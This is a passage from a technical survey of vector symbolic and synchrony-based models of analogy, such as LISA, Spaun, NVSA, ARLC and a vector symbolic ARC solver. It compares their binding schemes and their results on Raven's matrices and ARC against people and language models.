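Gayler and Levy's circuit also stops at the mapping. Its output is a sum of matched pairs, which has the same form as a substitution vector, so one could try multiplying it by a fact from the base. Suppose the mapping contains Mort × Jane, and the fact is "Mort hid", encoded as hide + (hider × Mort). The product contains hider × Jane, as it should, but it also turns "hide" into hide × Mort × Jane, which is noise, so the verb is missing from the conclusion. Kanerva had met the same difficulty with substitutions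 that must leave part of a record unchanged. A designer could keep the verb by adding hide × hide to the mapping, since this is a string of ones and multiplying by it changes nothing, but this would add more noise.

The most serious difference is the size of the problems. The Structure Mapping Engine has run on thousands of comparisons, some with dozens of relations. Drama's longest animal story has 13 statements, and Gayler and Levy's graphs have four vertices each.

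The vector models are closer to Forbus and colleagues' position on the need for explicit structure than the two sides' language suggests. By Forbus and colleagues' definition, an HRR of "the heart feels the arrow" is symbolic because it contains a relation and its bindings. Designers also supplied the relations in all the models that map them.

| Model | What the designers supplied | What the model worked out |
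|---|---|---|
| ACME | both situations in logical notation, the similarity of terms, the goals | which things correspond |
| Drama, by Eliasmith and Thagard | the statements and their roles, the features that make concepts alike, which statements matter | which things correspond |
| The circuit by Gayler and Levy | both graphs and the table of candidate matches | which vertices correspond |
| The unit by Emruli and Sandin | the encoding of each statement, the right answer for each training example | a rewriting rule that works for new objects |
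| The colour model by Goldowsky and Sarathy | the three axes, the position of each colour, the rule of adding and subtracting | the coordinates of the answer |

These models therefore bear on whether vectors can hold structured descriptions and carry out the matching, but not on whether a system could do without such descriptions. Drama uses vectors to suggest matches and a localist network to decide between them. Forbus and colleagues are open to such hybrids, and had themselves combined learned word vectors with the Structure Mapping Engine to detect paraphrases. The stronger claim that the matching itself can run on distributed vectors rests on Gayler and Levy's two small graphs.

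## Comparisons with human reasoners and simulated neurons

Both Drama and the circuit by Gayler and Levy find correspondences, but a program can do that without working as people do. People recall some episodes much more easily than others, struggle with some analogies that a computer solves immediately, and do all of this with neurons. Holyoak, who had designed ACME with Thagard, and fellow psychologist John Hummel started from these facts and built the main rival to the vector symbolic account of analogy, a model that binds roles to fillers without multiplying vectors.

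### Binding by timing

*Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) presents a model called LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies). It has a shared pool of units for features such as human, male and emotion. One pattern over these units represents John, and another represents the role of lover. LISA represents "John loves Mary" through binding by synchrony. The units for John fire at the same time as those for the lover, and a moment later the units for Mary fire with those for the beloved. In "Mary loves John" the same units fire in different combinations.

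Synchrony lasts only as long as the units are active, so LISA needs another way to store a statement in long-term memory. It uses permanent units for each object, role, role-filler pair and whole statement. When the unit for "John loves Mary" becomes active, the units for its two pairs compete and take turns firing, and each activates the features of its role and filler. Because these storage units are localist, Eliasmith and Thagard describe LISA as only partially distributed.

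LISA compares two situations by letting one, the driver, activate features while the units of the other compete to respond. Suppose the driver contains "John loves Mary" and the other situation contains "Bill likes Susan" and "Peter fears Beth". John resembles Bill and Peter equally, but loving shares two features with liking, being an emotion and being positive, and only the first with fearing. The unit for Bill as the one who likes therefore receives more input than the unit for Peter as the one who fears, and it passes some of that activation back to Bill. LISA then strengthens the connection between John and Bill, because their units were active together, and weakens the connection between John and Peter. If the next statement is "Mary gave John flowers", the new connections favour Susan and Bill as the counterparts of Mary and John.

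LISA retrieves episodes the same way it maps them, except that it can't form new connections to an episode that is still in long-term memory. It has to rely on shared features, so surface similarity matters more in retrieval than in mapping. MAC/FAC reproduces this difference with two separate programs that use different representations.

### Human findings that LISA reproduces

Hummel and Holyoak tested this account on experiments by Brian Ross, who taught students a probability formula with a worked example and then gave them a new problem. In one example, a company assigned cars to mechanics, and the number of cars was the quantity n in the formula. The new problem had either a similar story or a different one, such as assigning computers to students. Ross also kept similar objects in the same roles, reversed their roles, or used two groups of people so that object similarity didn't favor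 either way of matching the roles. He measured how often students recalled the right formula and how often they filled it in correctly.

Each row of the table gives the advantage of the first condition over the second.

| Conditions compared | Recall, people | Recall, LISA | Correct use, people | Correct use, LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar story: same roles against reversed roles | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 1.98 |
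| Different story: same roles against reversed roles | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.82 |
| Different story: neutral roles against reversed roles | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Different story with neutral roles against similar story with reversed roles | −0.22 | −1.3 | 0.16 | 0.94 |

The human figures are differences between proportions and LISA's are on its own scales, so only the signs and the order are comparable. The last row is the most informative, because it shows that a similar story with reversed roles makes the old problem easier to recall but harder to use, for both people and LISA. According to Hummel and Holyoak, no earlier model had simulated the whole pattern. The order of the four differences matches for recall but not quite for use.

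Like people, LISA also retrieves a story about a surgeon treating a brain tumour more readily than one about a general capturing a fortress when given a well-known puzzle. In the puzzle, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it, and the solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In an experiment by Keane, 88 percent of participants recalled the surgeon story and 12 percent recalled the general story. Once reminded of either story, about 86 percent solved the puzzle. LISA's retrieval score was 0.43 for the surgeon story and 0.23 for the general story, a much smaller gap than in people. It then mapped all seven objects correctly for the surgeon story and six of seven for the general story.

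Hummel and Holyoak wrote the statements and chose the features for all these simulations. For Ross's problems, they also activated the statement about who was assigned to what twice as often as the others, because it mattered most to the formula. In 2008, Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer introduced a successor called DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), which finds roles itself, although the modellers still chose the features. DORA starts with objects described only by lists of features. It compares two objects, for example two large animals, and makes the features they share into a new unit that it can then apply to other things as a role. By linking such roles in pairs, it can form relations such as "bigger than". In DORA, a role and its filler fire one directly after the other instead of together, as in the earlier model, which keeps them distinct even when they share feature units.

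### A limit on how much fits in mind

If groups of units must fire at different times, only a few groups can take turns before the first has to fire again. Hummel and Holyoak estimated from recordings in the visual systems of cats and monkeys that four to six groups could take turns this way. Their model LISA can therefore hold four to six role-filler pairs at once. "John loves Mary" takes two pairs and "Mary gave John flowers" takes three, so both fit, but a third statement may not.

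The timing of firing can also represent only one level of structure at a time. In "Sam believes that John loves Mary", the units for John and Mary must fire separately to show who loves whom, but the units for the whole inner sentence must fire together to represent what Sam believes. LISA handles the two levels in turn, first Sam and his belief, then John and Mary.

The same limits should appear in human reasoning, and the problem of the three boys and three dogs tests this. ACME solves it as easily as any other problem, and Drama solves it too. LISA failed even when Hummel and Holyoak let it consider all five statements about the boys together. It succeeded reliably only when it considered all ten statements about the boys and dogs at once, about twice its normal limit. People also find the problem hard. Six of eight college students solved it within three minutes, and they seem to work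 through it like a puzzle, noticing for instance that Steve and Fido each have only one trait.

LISA does better in the conditions that help people. Keane and colleagues found that people solved the problem faster when the lists began with the statements about Steve and Fido. When Hummel and Holyoak marked the first statement in each list as first, which gave the two statements a shared feature, LISA solved the problem while processing one statement at a time. It also succeeded when they replaced "Fido is hungry" with "Fido is clever", which resembles "Steve is smart".

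This is better evidence than a fit to recall rates, because the limit came from recordings of animal brains and not from the reasoning data. It is still slight, because Hummel and Holyoak rely on informal observation for the claim that people solve this problem differently from how they solve natural analogies, and they added the marker for the first statement by hand.

Unlike ACME, Drama and the Structure Mapping Engine, LISA can also match relations that have different numbers of arguments, because it compares their features. For example, most people told that Abe is tall and Bill is short would match Abe with Chris and Bill with Dean in "Chris is taller than Dean". LISA can make the same match, but Hummel and Holyoak offer the example as a thought experiment and have no data on it.

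### What binding by multiplication loses

In *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, Holyoak and Hummel (2000) argue that people cannot bind roles to fillers with tensor products or HRRs, because these violate role-filler independence. In their view, the representation of John should reflect that he is the same person whether he runs or eats.

Suppose the vector for running is [1, 0], the vector for eating is [0, 1] and the vector for John is [1, 1]. The outer product of running and John is a grid with 1, 1 in the first row and 0, 0 in the second. For eating and John, the rows are swapped. The grids have no active element in common, although both are about John.

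In general, the similarity of two tensor products is the similarity of the roles multiplied by the similarity of the fillers. Synchrony amounts to adding the role and filler vectors, which LISA keeps on separate units. If the vectors have equal lengths, the similarity of two such sums is the average of the role similarity and the filler similarity. In the next table, running and walking have a similarity of 0.5, as do John and Bill, while running and eating have a similarity of 0.

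| Pairs compared | Similarity of roles | Similarity of fillers | After multiplying | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John runs, Bill runs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| John runs, John walks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| John runs, John eats | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite roles, opposite fillers | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The last row is Holyoak and Hummel's most extreme case. If both the roles and the fillers are exact opposites, multiplication makes the two pairs identical. Holyoak and Hummel see a general trade-off, in which a code that binds more clearly must preserve less similarity. HRRs have the same trade-off and a further problem, because many different grids would compress to the same vector.

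Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a nervous system that relied on multiplication for binding could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language. *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics* (2024) summarises a 2020 paper by the same pair as arguing that adding vectors is more faithful to how people combine concepts.

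### Replies to the objection

One reply follows from Holyoak and Hummel's own formula, in which two role-filler pairs with the same role are exactly as similar as their fillers. A model that compares episodes role by role therefore keeps the similarities it needs, as Plate's scores for the Spot episode show. It loses them only when the same filler appears in different roles.

Plate's encoding also covers that case, because it adds the participants' plain vectors to the sum. If "John loves Mary" consists only of a verb and two bound pairs, it shares one of its three parts with "Mary loves John", which gives a similarity of 0.33. With plain vectors for John and Mary added, it shares three of five parts, and the similarity rises to 0.6. Plate added these vectors to help retrieve analogies, not to answer Hummel and Holyoak. A critic could fairly say that the designer has used addition to restore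 by hand the similarity that multiplication removed.

Some of the objection applies only to particular schemes. Holyoak and Hummel point out that John occupies one set of units as the agent of a relation and a different set as its object. This is true of the tensor model of analogy by Halford and colleagues, which multiplies a relation by its two arguments in order. In Smolensky's scheme and in HRRs, John has a single vector, and each role has its own. *Chunks, bindings, STAR, and Holographic Reduced Representations* (1998), a commentary on Halford's model, argues that comparison with other vector schemes favoured the model less clearly than Halford and colleagues claimed. The worry about compression matters less in practice because clean-up usually recovers the right vector.

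Addition also has a drawback, because a plain sum doesn't record who loves whom. LISA avoids this confusion only by keeping role-filler pairs apart in time, which limits it to four to six pairs and one level of structure. An HRR can hold many pairs and several levels in one vector at once, but its code for John-as-lover is nothing like its code for John.

LISA also needs many units, because its long-term memory has a separate one for each role-filler pair. Holyoak and Hummel regard such fixed bindings as necessary for storage. The two sides therefore agree that a brain needs codes for particular combinations, but disagree about how it represents those combinations while thinking.

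Brain recordings could help distinguish LISA from vector symbolic systems, but it would not be enough to find that the same neurons respond to John as lover and as loved. That would fit both accounts, because a vector symbolic system also has to represent John alone before binding him and again after unbinding him. An experimenter would have to find the neurons that represent the whole thought and check whether John's pattern is still present there.

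### Whether synchrony works as the model needs

Stewart and Eliasmith consider LISA the less plausible brain model, partly because they estimated it would need billions of neural groups. Hummel and Holyoak had tried to avoid such numbers by proposing that a new combination starts as a pattern of synchronized firing and gets a permanent unit only when the brain needs to store it.

That proposal faces another of Stewart and Eliasmith's criticisms. Neuroscientists who study synchrony suppose that firing together binds features. In LISA, a unit for the pair "John as lover" already exists, and its rhythm makes John's units and the lover's units fire together. Synchrony is the result of a binding that some other process has already made. A version of LISA that built its pairs from synchrony alone would answer the criticism, but the 1997 model that Hummel and Holyoak describe doesn't work that way.

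Hummel and Holyoak acknowledged that the evidence for synchrony in the brain was controversial, and said that their theory needs only some temporary tag that is separate from how strongly a unit fires. This makes the theory harder to test, and so harder to refute, with evidence from neuroscience. The estimate of four to six pairs depends on synchrony, so a different tag could have a different limit.

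### Raven's matrices in spiking neurons

Much of the evidence from simulated neurons for vector symbolic models comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. Each problem shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last cell blank, and the person chooses the missing figure from eight options. In one simple example, the number of triangles goes up by one across each row, the triangles keep the same orientation, and every row contains a circle, a square and a diamond as background shapes. Together, these three rules determine what belongs in the blank cell. The problems resemble analogies because the same relations between figures hold in each row, even when the figures themselves differ.

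In *A Neural Model of Rule Generation in Inductive Reasoning*, Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2011) wanted to explain where the rules people use to solve Raven's Progressive Matrices come from. An influential earlier model by Carpenter, Just and Shell chose from a list of rules that its designers wrote in advance. The psychologist Earl Hunt had pointed out in 1973 that if people also choose from a known list, the test measures acquired knowledge, though psychologists use it to measure the ability to solve new problems.

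Rasmussen and Eliasmith encoded each cell as an HRR, a sum of pairs such as (shape ⊛ circle) + (number ⊛ three). For two neighbouring cells A and B, they computed the vector that turns A into B:

T = A′ ⊛ B

where A′ is the approximate inverse of A. The model works through the grid row by row, computes T for each pair of neighbours and keeps a running average. If the first row shows one, two and three circles and the second shows one, two and three squares, the change in number builds up in the average while the effects of the shapes fade, much as in Emruli and Sandin's unit. To fill the blank, the model binds the average to the cell before it and picks the option most similar to the result.

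The whole circuit has about 42,000 simulated spiking neurons. More than half of them perform two circular convolutions. About 10,000 more belong to a clean-up memory, which stores rules from earlier problems and refines them each time they recur. Rasmussen and Eliasmith thus reply to Hunt that people do build up a store of rules, but must first generate a rule well enough to recognise it.

To check that a rule was general, they applied one learned from a grid of circles, squares and triangles, in which the number of shapes went up by one, to four squares. The result was most similar to the option with five squares, though neither four nor five squares had appeared in the examples. Whether a rule extends to new numbers in this way depends on how the designers encode numbers. If each number had an unrelated random vector, the step from one to two would not help to predict what follows four.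 The rule extends if the same binding turns every number into the next, but then the vocabulary already includes the idea of adding one.

Rasmussen and Eliasmith compared the model with people by looking for the same broad effects:

- People improve within a test and when they take it again. The model finds the answer faster and more clearly on later problems that use the same rules, because of the clean-up memory.
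- People get different problems right on different occasions. So does the model, although its average stays stable.
- People differ both in mental capacity and in strategy. The model's accuracy varies with the length of its vectors and with how readily it accepts a rule.

These matches are only qualitative, and the last is weak, since almost any model with two adjustable settings could produce a spread of scores. The modellers supplied the vectors for each cell and did not model vision. An ordinary program outside the neural circuit fed in the cells, judged whether a rule was good enough, and combined several rules when a problem needed them. The simulated neurons therefore do the averaging, but the program handles much of what makes the harder problems difficult.

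### Spaun

In 2012, Eliasmith's group published Spaun, a much larger model that uses the same idea. It has 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, takes images of digits as input and answers by writing with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list, counting and answering questions about a list, without being rewired between tasks. A cue at the start of the input specifies the task.

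One of Spaun's tasks has the same form as the simplest Raven's problems. For example, Spaun sees 1, 2, 3, then 5, 6, 7, then 3, 4 and a blank, and has to write 5. It compresses each image into an HRR, computes the transformation between neighbouring cells, averages the transformations and applies the result. It scored 88 percent after an adjustment, since it had to produce an answer while people choose one of eight. College students get 89 percent on the Raven's problems that need only this kind of rule.

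The near-identical scores are less impressive than they look because Spaun saw digits, whereas the students saw unfamiliar figures and had to decide which features mattered. Spaun's designers also built the number vectors so that binding with one fixed vector turns each number into the next. Unlike the 2011 model, Spaun runs vision, memory, the choice of steps and the written answer all in simulated neurons, so no outside program prepares the cells or selects the answer.

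The fact that an algorithm can run in simulated neurons is limited evidence that the brain uses it. Rasmussen and Eliasmith's method calculates the connection strengths for whatever vector operation a modeller chooses, and it works with different models of the neuron. Their circuit shows that neurons could perform circular convolution or hold a rule in memory for a few seconds, but not that real neurons do so, because the same method would yield a working circuit for many other algorithms.

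### Rival encodings that fit the same data

Fits to behaviour have a similar weakness, because models with quite different encodings often reproduce the same result. In a later experiment by Spellman and Holyoak, participants matched countries on two imaginary planets. Barebrute was poorer than one neighbour and militarily stronger than another, so it could match either a poor country, Hungerall, or a strong one, Millpower. Participants who had been thinking about economics preferred Hungerall by 43 percent to 35, and those who had been thinking about armies preferred Millpower by 65 percent to 29. LISA reproduced this shift when Hummel and Holyoak activated the favoured statement earlier and more often. ACME, which has no synchrony or features, had already reproduced it with weaker signals from less relevant statements.

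HRRs and LISA overlap in the same way. Wharton and colleagues asked people which earlier sentences a cue such as "the judge was alerted by the rescue worker" brought to mind. People recalled a sentence with similar characters in the same roles ("the lawyer was warned by the paramedic") 80 percent of the time, and one with the roles reversed ("the attorney cautioned the firefighter") 67 percent of the time. LISA's retrieval scores for these two cases were 0.37 and 0.28.

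Suppose an HRR encodes each sentence as the sum of its verb, its unbound participants, its agent bound to the agent role and its patient bound to the patient role, and that the matching verbs and people have a similarity of 0.5. The sentence about the lawyer scores 0.5, because all four parts match by half. The sentence about the attorney scores 0.25, because only the verb and the unbound participants match. This again matches the human order, so the experiment can't distinguish binding by synchrony from binding by convolution. A case where the two models fail differently would be more useful. For example, people's errors could either rise gradually as a statement grows, as in an HRR, or jump once it has more than about five role-filler pairs, as in LISA.

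Some results may not require binding. In *An emergent approach to analogical inference* (2013), an ordinary feedforward network learned facts about two families, each with a mother, father, daughter, son and dog. Given a person and a relation, it learned by backpropagation to name the person or thing that completed the statement. When tested on who walks the dog in one of the families, a fact it had never learned, the network gave the answer that fitted the parallel between the families, even when surface features suggested someone else. It relied on surface features early in training and shifted to relations later, as children do.

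The network has no mechanism for binding or mapping, and it learned only a small closed world, so it doesn't meet Marcus's requirement that a rule extend to items outside the training examples. It still shows the childhood shift from objects to relations, which Drama reproduced with a hand-set weight on similarity, and it uses neither of the disputed encodings. The researchers conclude that either such a network does something like mapping without a separate mechanism for it, or some tasks psychologists have used to test analogy can be solved without analogy.

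## Results on Raven's matrices and ARC

Rasmussen and Eliasmith's spiking model of Raven's matrices worked on cells that its designers had already encoded, and its behaviour matched people's only in broad outline. Public test collections allow a firmer comparison, because very different systems attempt the same problems. One widely used collection, RAVEN, consists of computer-generated puzzles. Each panel of a puzzle contains between one and nine shapes, arranged in one of seven layouts, from a single shape in the centre to a grid with nine positions. The type, size, colour, number and position of the shapes each follow a rule along the rows, and the rules come in four kinds:

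- constant: the value stays the same within a row
- progression: the value rises or falls by one or two at each step
- arithmetic: the third value is the sum or the difference of the first two
- distribute three: the same three values appear in every row, in a shifted order

With eight options for the missing panel, guessing would give 12.5 percent.

### Hand-written rules behind a trained vision network

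*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) presents NVSA, a solver that starts from the images. Each type, size, colour and position has a fixed random string of 512 +1s and −1s. Multiplying one string of each kind gives the vector for an object, such as a large dark square in the centre, and the vector for a panel is the sum of its objects. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to turn the picture of a panel into this sum. Comparing the network's output with the vectors for all 6,600 possible objects gives a probability for each value of each attribute.

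The reasoning stage encodes numbers differently, as powers of a single vector z, like the coordinates in Goldowsky and Sarathy's colour model. Binding z² to z³ therefore gives z⁵, the vector for 5. NVSA binds the first two panels of each complete row and measures how closely the result resembles the third panel to check whether the third value is the sum of the first two. It binds all three panels of a row to check for the distribute-three rule. Binding ignores order, so two rows with the same three values give the same product. Unbinding the last row's two known panels from that product leaves the missing one. For each attribute, NVSA applies the most probable rule, then picks the answer option closest to its prediction.

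NVSA solved 87.7 percent of the puzzles in RAVEN and 68.3 percent of those in PGM, another collection. It scored 88.1 percent on I-RAVEN, a version researchers made because a pattern in RAVEN's answer options gives away the right one. A network called CoPINet had done better on RAVEN when it was given only the eight options than when it was also given the puzzle. Most earlier deep networks scored below 50 percent on I-RAVEN, but NVSA avoided this drop because it predicts the missing panel before using the options.

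Vectors also save time. A symbolic search tries combinations of possible values one by one, whereas NVSA adds the vectors for all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and binds the sums once. On 2,000 puzzles with the nine-position layout, an unrestricted symbolic search took 10.7 days and NVSA's reasoning stage took 63 minutes. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 97.5 and 96.9 percent.

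For that comparison, the researchers gave both programs the true attributes of every panel. When NVSA starts from images, it solves only 54.3 percent of the nine-position puzzles, so most of its errors there must come from vision rather than reasoning.

The vision network was also the only part that learned. Hersche and colleagues wrote the rules, fixed the vectors, and gave the system the rule for each attribute during training. Even so, the network could not recognise objects whose combination of attributes was missing from its training images, as Holyoak and Hummel's objection to multiplication would lead us to expect. The product vector for a small dark triangle has nothing in common with the vectors for small squares or dark circles, so training on those doesn't help. An encoding that adds as well as multiplies raised accuracy on new combinations to at most 72 percent.

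### Learning the rules as vector operations

Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, replaced the written rules with a template that a system called Learn-VRF fills in from examples. The template binds three vectors together and then unbinds three others. Binding adds the encoded values and unbinding subtracts them, so the template amounts to

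missing value = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) − (c₄ + c₅ + c₆)

Each slot holds a weighted blend of the visible panels and a neutral vector that stands for zero, and training adjusts the weights. The first row has values a, b and c, and the two known values in the last row are p and q. The rules fit the template as follows.

| Rule | Missing value |
|---|---|
| Constant | q |
| Progression | q + q − p |
| Arithmetic, sum | p + q |
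| Arithmetic, difference | p − q |
| Distribute three | a + b + c − p − q |

The formulas that Learn-VRF learned can be read from its weights, and some are longer than necessary. For the difference rule, it learned (q + q + p) − (q + q + q), which simplifies to p − q.

Learn-VRF receives the true attributes instead of images. It solved 84.1 percent of the I-RAVEN puzzles, and 81.0 percent after a single pass through the training data. Most of its errors came from layouts where the position of the shapes can follow a rule. Some of those rules are logical. Under one, the third panel has a shape wherever either of the first two has one, which no sum or difference of whole panels can express. Such rules govern about 24 percent of the puzzles in the layout with four positions. Hersche and colleagues therefore put the maximum accuracy on that layout at 76.1 percent, and Learn-VRF reached 73.5.

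*Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) introduces ARLC, which improves on Learn-VRF. Learn-VRF needs a separate set of formulas for each row because its slots refer to fixed positions in the matrix. In ARLC the slots refer to "this row" and "the other rows", so one set serves all three. ARLC's template also has twelve slots instead of six. ARLC has 480 trainable weights, and the researchers trained it only on the four-position layout.

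| System | Input | Trainable weights | Single central shape (%) | Nine positions (%) | Average of seven layouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL, a deep network | images | 961,000 | 99.9 | 43.0 | 84.3 |
| NVSA | images | vision network only | 99.8 | 54.3 | 88.1 |
| A separate small network for each attribute | true attributes | 300,000 | 97.6 | 61.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model | true attributes | 175 billion | 86.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
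| Learn-VRF | true attributes | 5,000 | 99.1 | 50.9 | 84.1 |
| ARLC | true attributes | 480 | 98.4 | 80.0 | 92.4 |

Camposampiero and colleagues reran Learn-VRF from ten random starting points and it averaged 79.5 percent, so the gap between it and ARLC may be wider than the table shows.

ARLC has the highest average, but the first two systems in the table worked from images of the puzzles and the others did not. Given the true attributes, NVSA's hand-written rules solved 96.9 percent of the nine-position puzzles, well above ARLC's 80.0. ARLC gained 12.9 points over Learn-VRF, and 8.1 of them came mainly from the designers' choice to encode number and position separately. A version of ARLC with hand-written formulas scored 92.4 percent, the same as the version that learned them, and further training raised the hand-written version to 92.6. This suggests that learning fills in the formula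 template about as well as a person can, and that the template limits accuracy.

The template can also fit the wrong rule. Camposampiero and colleagues give the rows 9, 0, 9 and 6, 3, 9, followed by 3, 2 and a blank. The sum rule predicts 5. The formula for distribute three checks only totals, so it also fits both complete rows, but it predicts 13. Their remedy uses the extra slots to check that the first row and the first column have the same total, as they must under distribute three. Here the first column, 9, 6, 3, also adds up to 18, so the check would miss this case, although it would catch many others.

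The best evidence for these systems comes from a test on combinations of attribute and rule that were missing from the training set. The researchers removed every puzzle in which, for example, size followed the sum or difference rule, and then tested the system on those puzzles. Learn-VRF scored at least 98.8 percent on each of the eleven combinations, and ARLC at least 98.6 percent. GPT-3 scored between 66 and 95 percent, and the separate small networks between 15 and 75 percent.

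The result shows an advantage of a common vector format. Sizes and colours both become vectors of the same length, so a formula learned on colours also works on sizes. But the designers chose to share one set of formulas across all attributes, whereas each comparison network handled a single attribute and could not use what the others had learned. A network never trained on an arithmetic rule for size therefore had little chance of applying one, even if another network had learned the rule for colour.

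### Longer rows and larger numbers

*Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, compared ARLC with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 70B. It used only the layout with a single central shape, because GPT-3 could do well on the four-position and nine-position layouts from the last row alone. Each attribute was written as rows of numbers, so that given the rows 8, 2, 6 and 1, 0, 1 and the incomplete row 8, 7, the model should answer 1.

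GPT-4's score depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. It scored 56.0 percent when it had to choose among the eight options, and 93.2 percent when they asked about one attribute at a time, left out the options, and took the majority of seven answers. ARLC scored 98.4 percent. GPT-4 got only 73.6 percent of the arithmetic values right, but was almost perfect on the other three kinds of rule. Nearly half of its errors, 32 out of 68, fit a rule that it could have inferred from part of the matrix, such as the last row alone.

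The researchers then made harder puzzles with ten columns instead of three and with values ranging up to 50, 100 or 1,000. The next table shows the percentage of values each system got right when the rule was arithmetic, with the accuracy on whole puzzles in brackets.

| System | 3 columns, original range | 10 columns, range 50 | 10 columns, range 100 | 10 columns, range 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
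| Llama-3 70B | 45.0 (85.0) | 1.5 (76.8) | 2.6 (73.0) | 0.4 (74.2) |
| GPT-4 | 73.6 (93.2) | 30.4 (82.2) | 25.1 (79.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| ARLC, learned formulas | 99.9 (98.4) | 81.6 (95.0) | 78.8 (95.0) | 61.6 (90.6) |
| ARLC, hand-written formulas | 100.0 (97.2) | 99.8 (100.0) | 100.0 (100.0) | 99.5 (99.7) |

The researchers adapted ARLC to the longer rows by giving its template 22 slots. For the larger ranges, they replaced its stored list of number vectors without retraining it. This generalisation is impressive, but it comes from the vectors. Binding z¹² to z³⁰ gives z⁴² whatever the training examples contained, so ARLC only has to learn which panels to add. The difference between the last two rows of the table shows how much performance is lost by learning the formulas. The learned formulas only approximate the exact ones, and they do worse as the range of numbers grows.

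GPT-4 had to do the sums without such help, and it could not write out any steps because the prompt told it to return only the missing number. A person adding nine three-digit numbers at a glance would also do badly. The comparison therefore measures unaided mental arithmetic more than the ability to find relations. The researchers ran these tests in 2024, so the scores don't show what language models can do at the end of 2026.

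### ARC

Raven's puzzles draw on a short list of rules, which a designer can write down. François Chollet devised the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to prevent this by giving every task its own rule. Each task shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how each input grid becomes its output grid, then produce the output for a new input without any options to choose from. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The rules assume only what people know about objects, counting, goals and basic geometry.

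The original version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks, 400 harder public evaluation tasks and a private set. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and its rules take more steps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers on an online platform solved, on average, 77 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks.

Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe what they believe to be the first vector symbolic solver for ARC. It represents an object by three HRR vectors, one each for its colour, its centre and its shape. Positions are again powers of vectors, one for each axis, so nearby positions have similar vectors. One of the tasks they analyse shows stripes of different heights, and the rule is to recolour the shortest one red and the tallest one blue.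 The solver goes through these steps:

1. **Grid size.** If the input and output grids have the same size in every example, the solver assumes the same for the test grid.
2. **Objects.** It has six definitions of an object, such as "touching pixels of one colour" or "all pixels of one colour". It tries first the definition that gives few objects and clear matches between input and output.
3. **Actions.** It pairs each output stripe with the most similar input stripe. Their centres and shapes agree and their colours differ, so it considers only actions that change colour.
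4. **Conditions.** It has to learn which stripes to recolour. It compares the vectors of the stripes it recolours with those it doesn't, and concludes that shape is the property that matters. To check such a guess, it can train on all the examples but one and test on the one left out.
5. **Values.** A small network learns to turn the shape vector into the vector for a colour, red for short stripes and blue for tall ones.
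6. **Answer.** It applies the rule to every stripe in the test grid and draws the results.

The network in the fourth step is a single vector of the same length as the shape vector, and we can view it as a picture. Its dot product with a stripe's shape determines how likely the solver is to recolour that stripe. Short stripes cover only the middle of the picture, which contributes almost nothing, and the solver recolours stripes with a score near zero. Medium stripes also reach a negative region, so the solver doesn't recolour them. Tall stripes extend further into a positive region that outweighs the negative one, so the solver recolours them too.

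This is easy to interpret, but it is not quite the rule of the task. The solver looks at each stripe separately, so it has learned "short" and "tall" rather than "shortest" and "tallest". If every stripe in a test grid were tall, it would presumably paint them all blue. Joffe and Eliasmith list the inability to compare objects among the solver's limitations. It was right every time on simple tasks that recolour objects by their size, but this limitation reduced its accuracy to 32 percent on tasks that recolour them by comparing sizes.

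When several actions would explain an example, the solver prefers the smallest set of actions that explains all the examples. In another task, four corner-shaped pieces move to the corners of a small grid. Moving one piece by a particular distance explains one of the eight output objects. Placing it in the top right corner explains two, because a piece also ends up there in the other example. The solver therefore chooses fixed destinations.

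### Scores and failures of the vector symbolic solver

Joffe and Eliasmith counted separately how often the solver could reproduce the examples in a task and how often it then got the test right.

| Test | Tasks with all examples reproduced (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, training tasks | 48.8 | 10.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation tasks | 33.5 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2, evaluation tasks | 11.7 | 0.0 |
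| MiniARC (grids of 5 by 5) | 55.0 | 13.4 |
| 1D-ARC (grids with a single row) | 92.9 | 83.1 |
| Sort-of-ARC (move certain objects by one cell) | 99.4 | 94.5 |

The solver does not train on the training tasks, which are just easier than the evaluation tasks. The gap between the two columns is the most informative result. The solver found an explanation that fit the examples in nearly half of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but it solved only about one task in nine. Reproducing the examples shows little, because one of the solver's actions can create any object in any place. The hard part is finding an explanation that also fits the test case.

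On 1D-ARC the solver easily beat GPT-4, which averaged about 42 percent across the 18 types of task. Joffe and Eliasmith report that the solver uses a tiny fraction of the computation GPT-4 does, which is plausible for a program that trains a few single-layer networks on a handful of examples. GPT-4 did better on one type, reversing a pattern, where it scored 70 percent and the solver scored 12, because the solver has no action for reflection.

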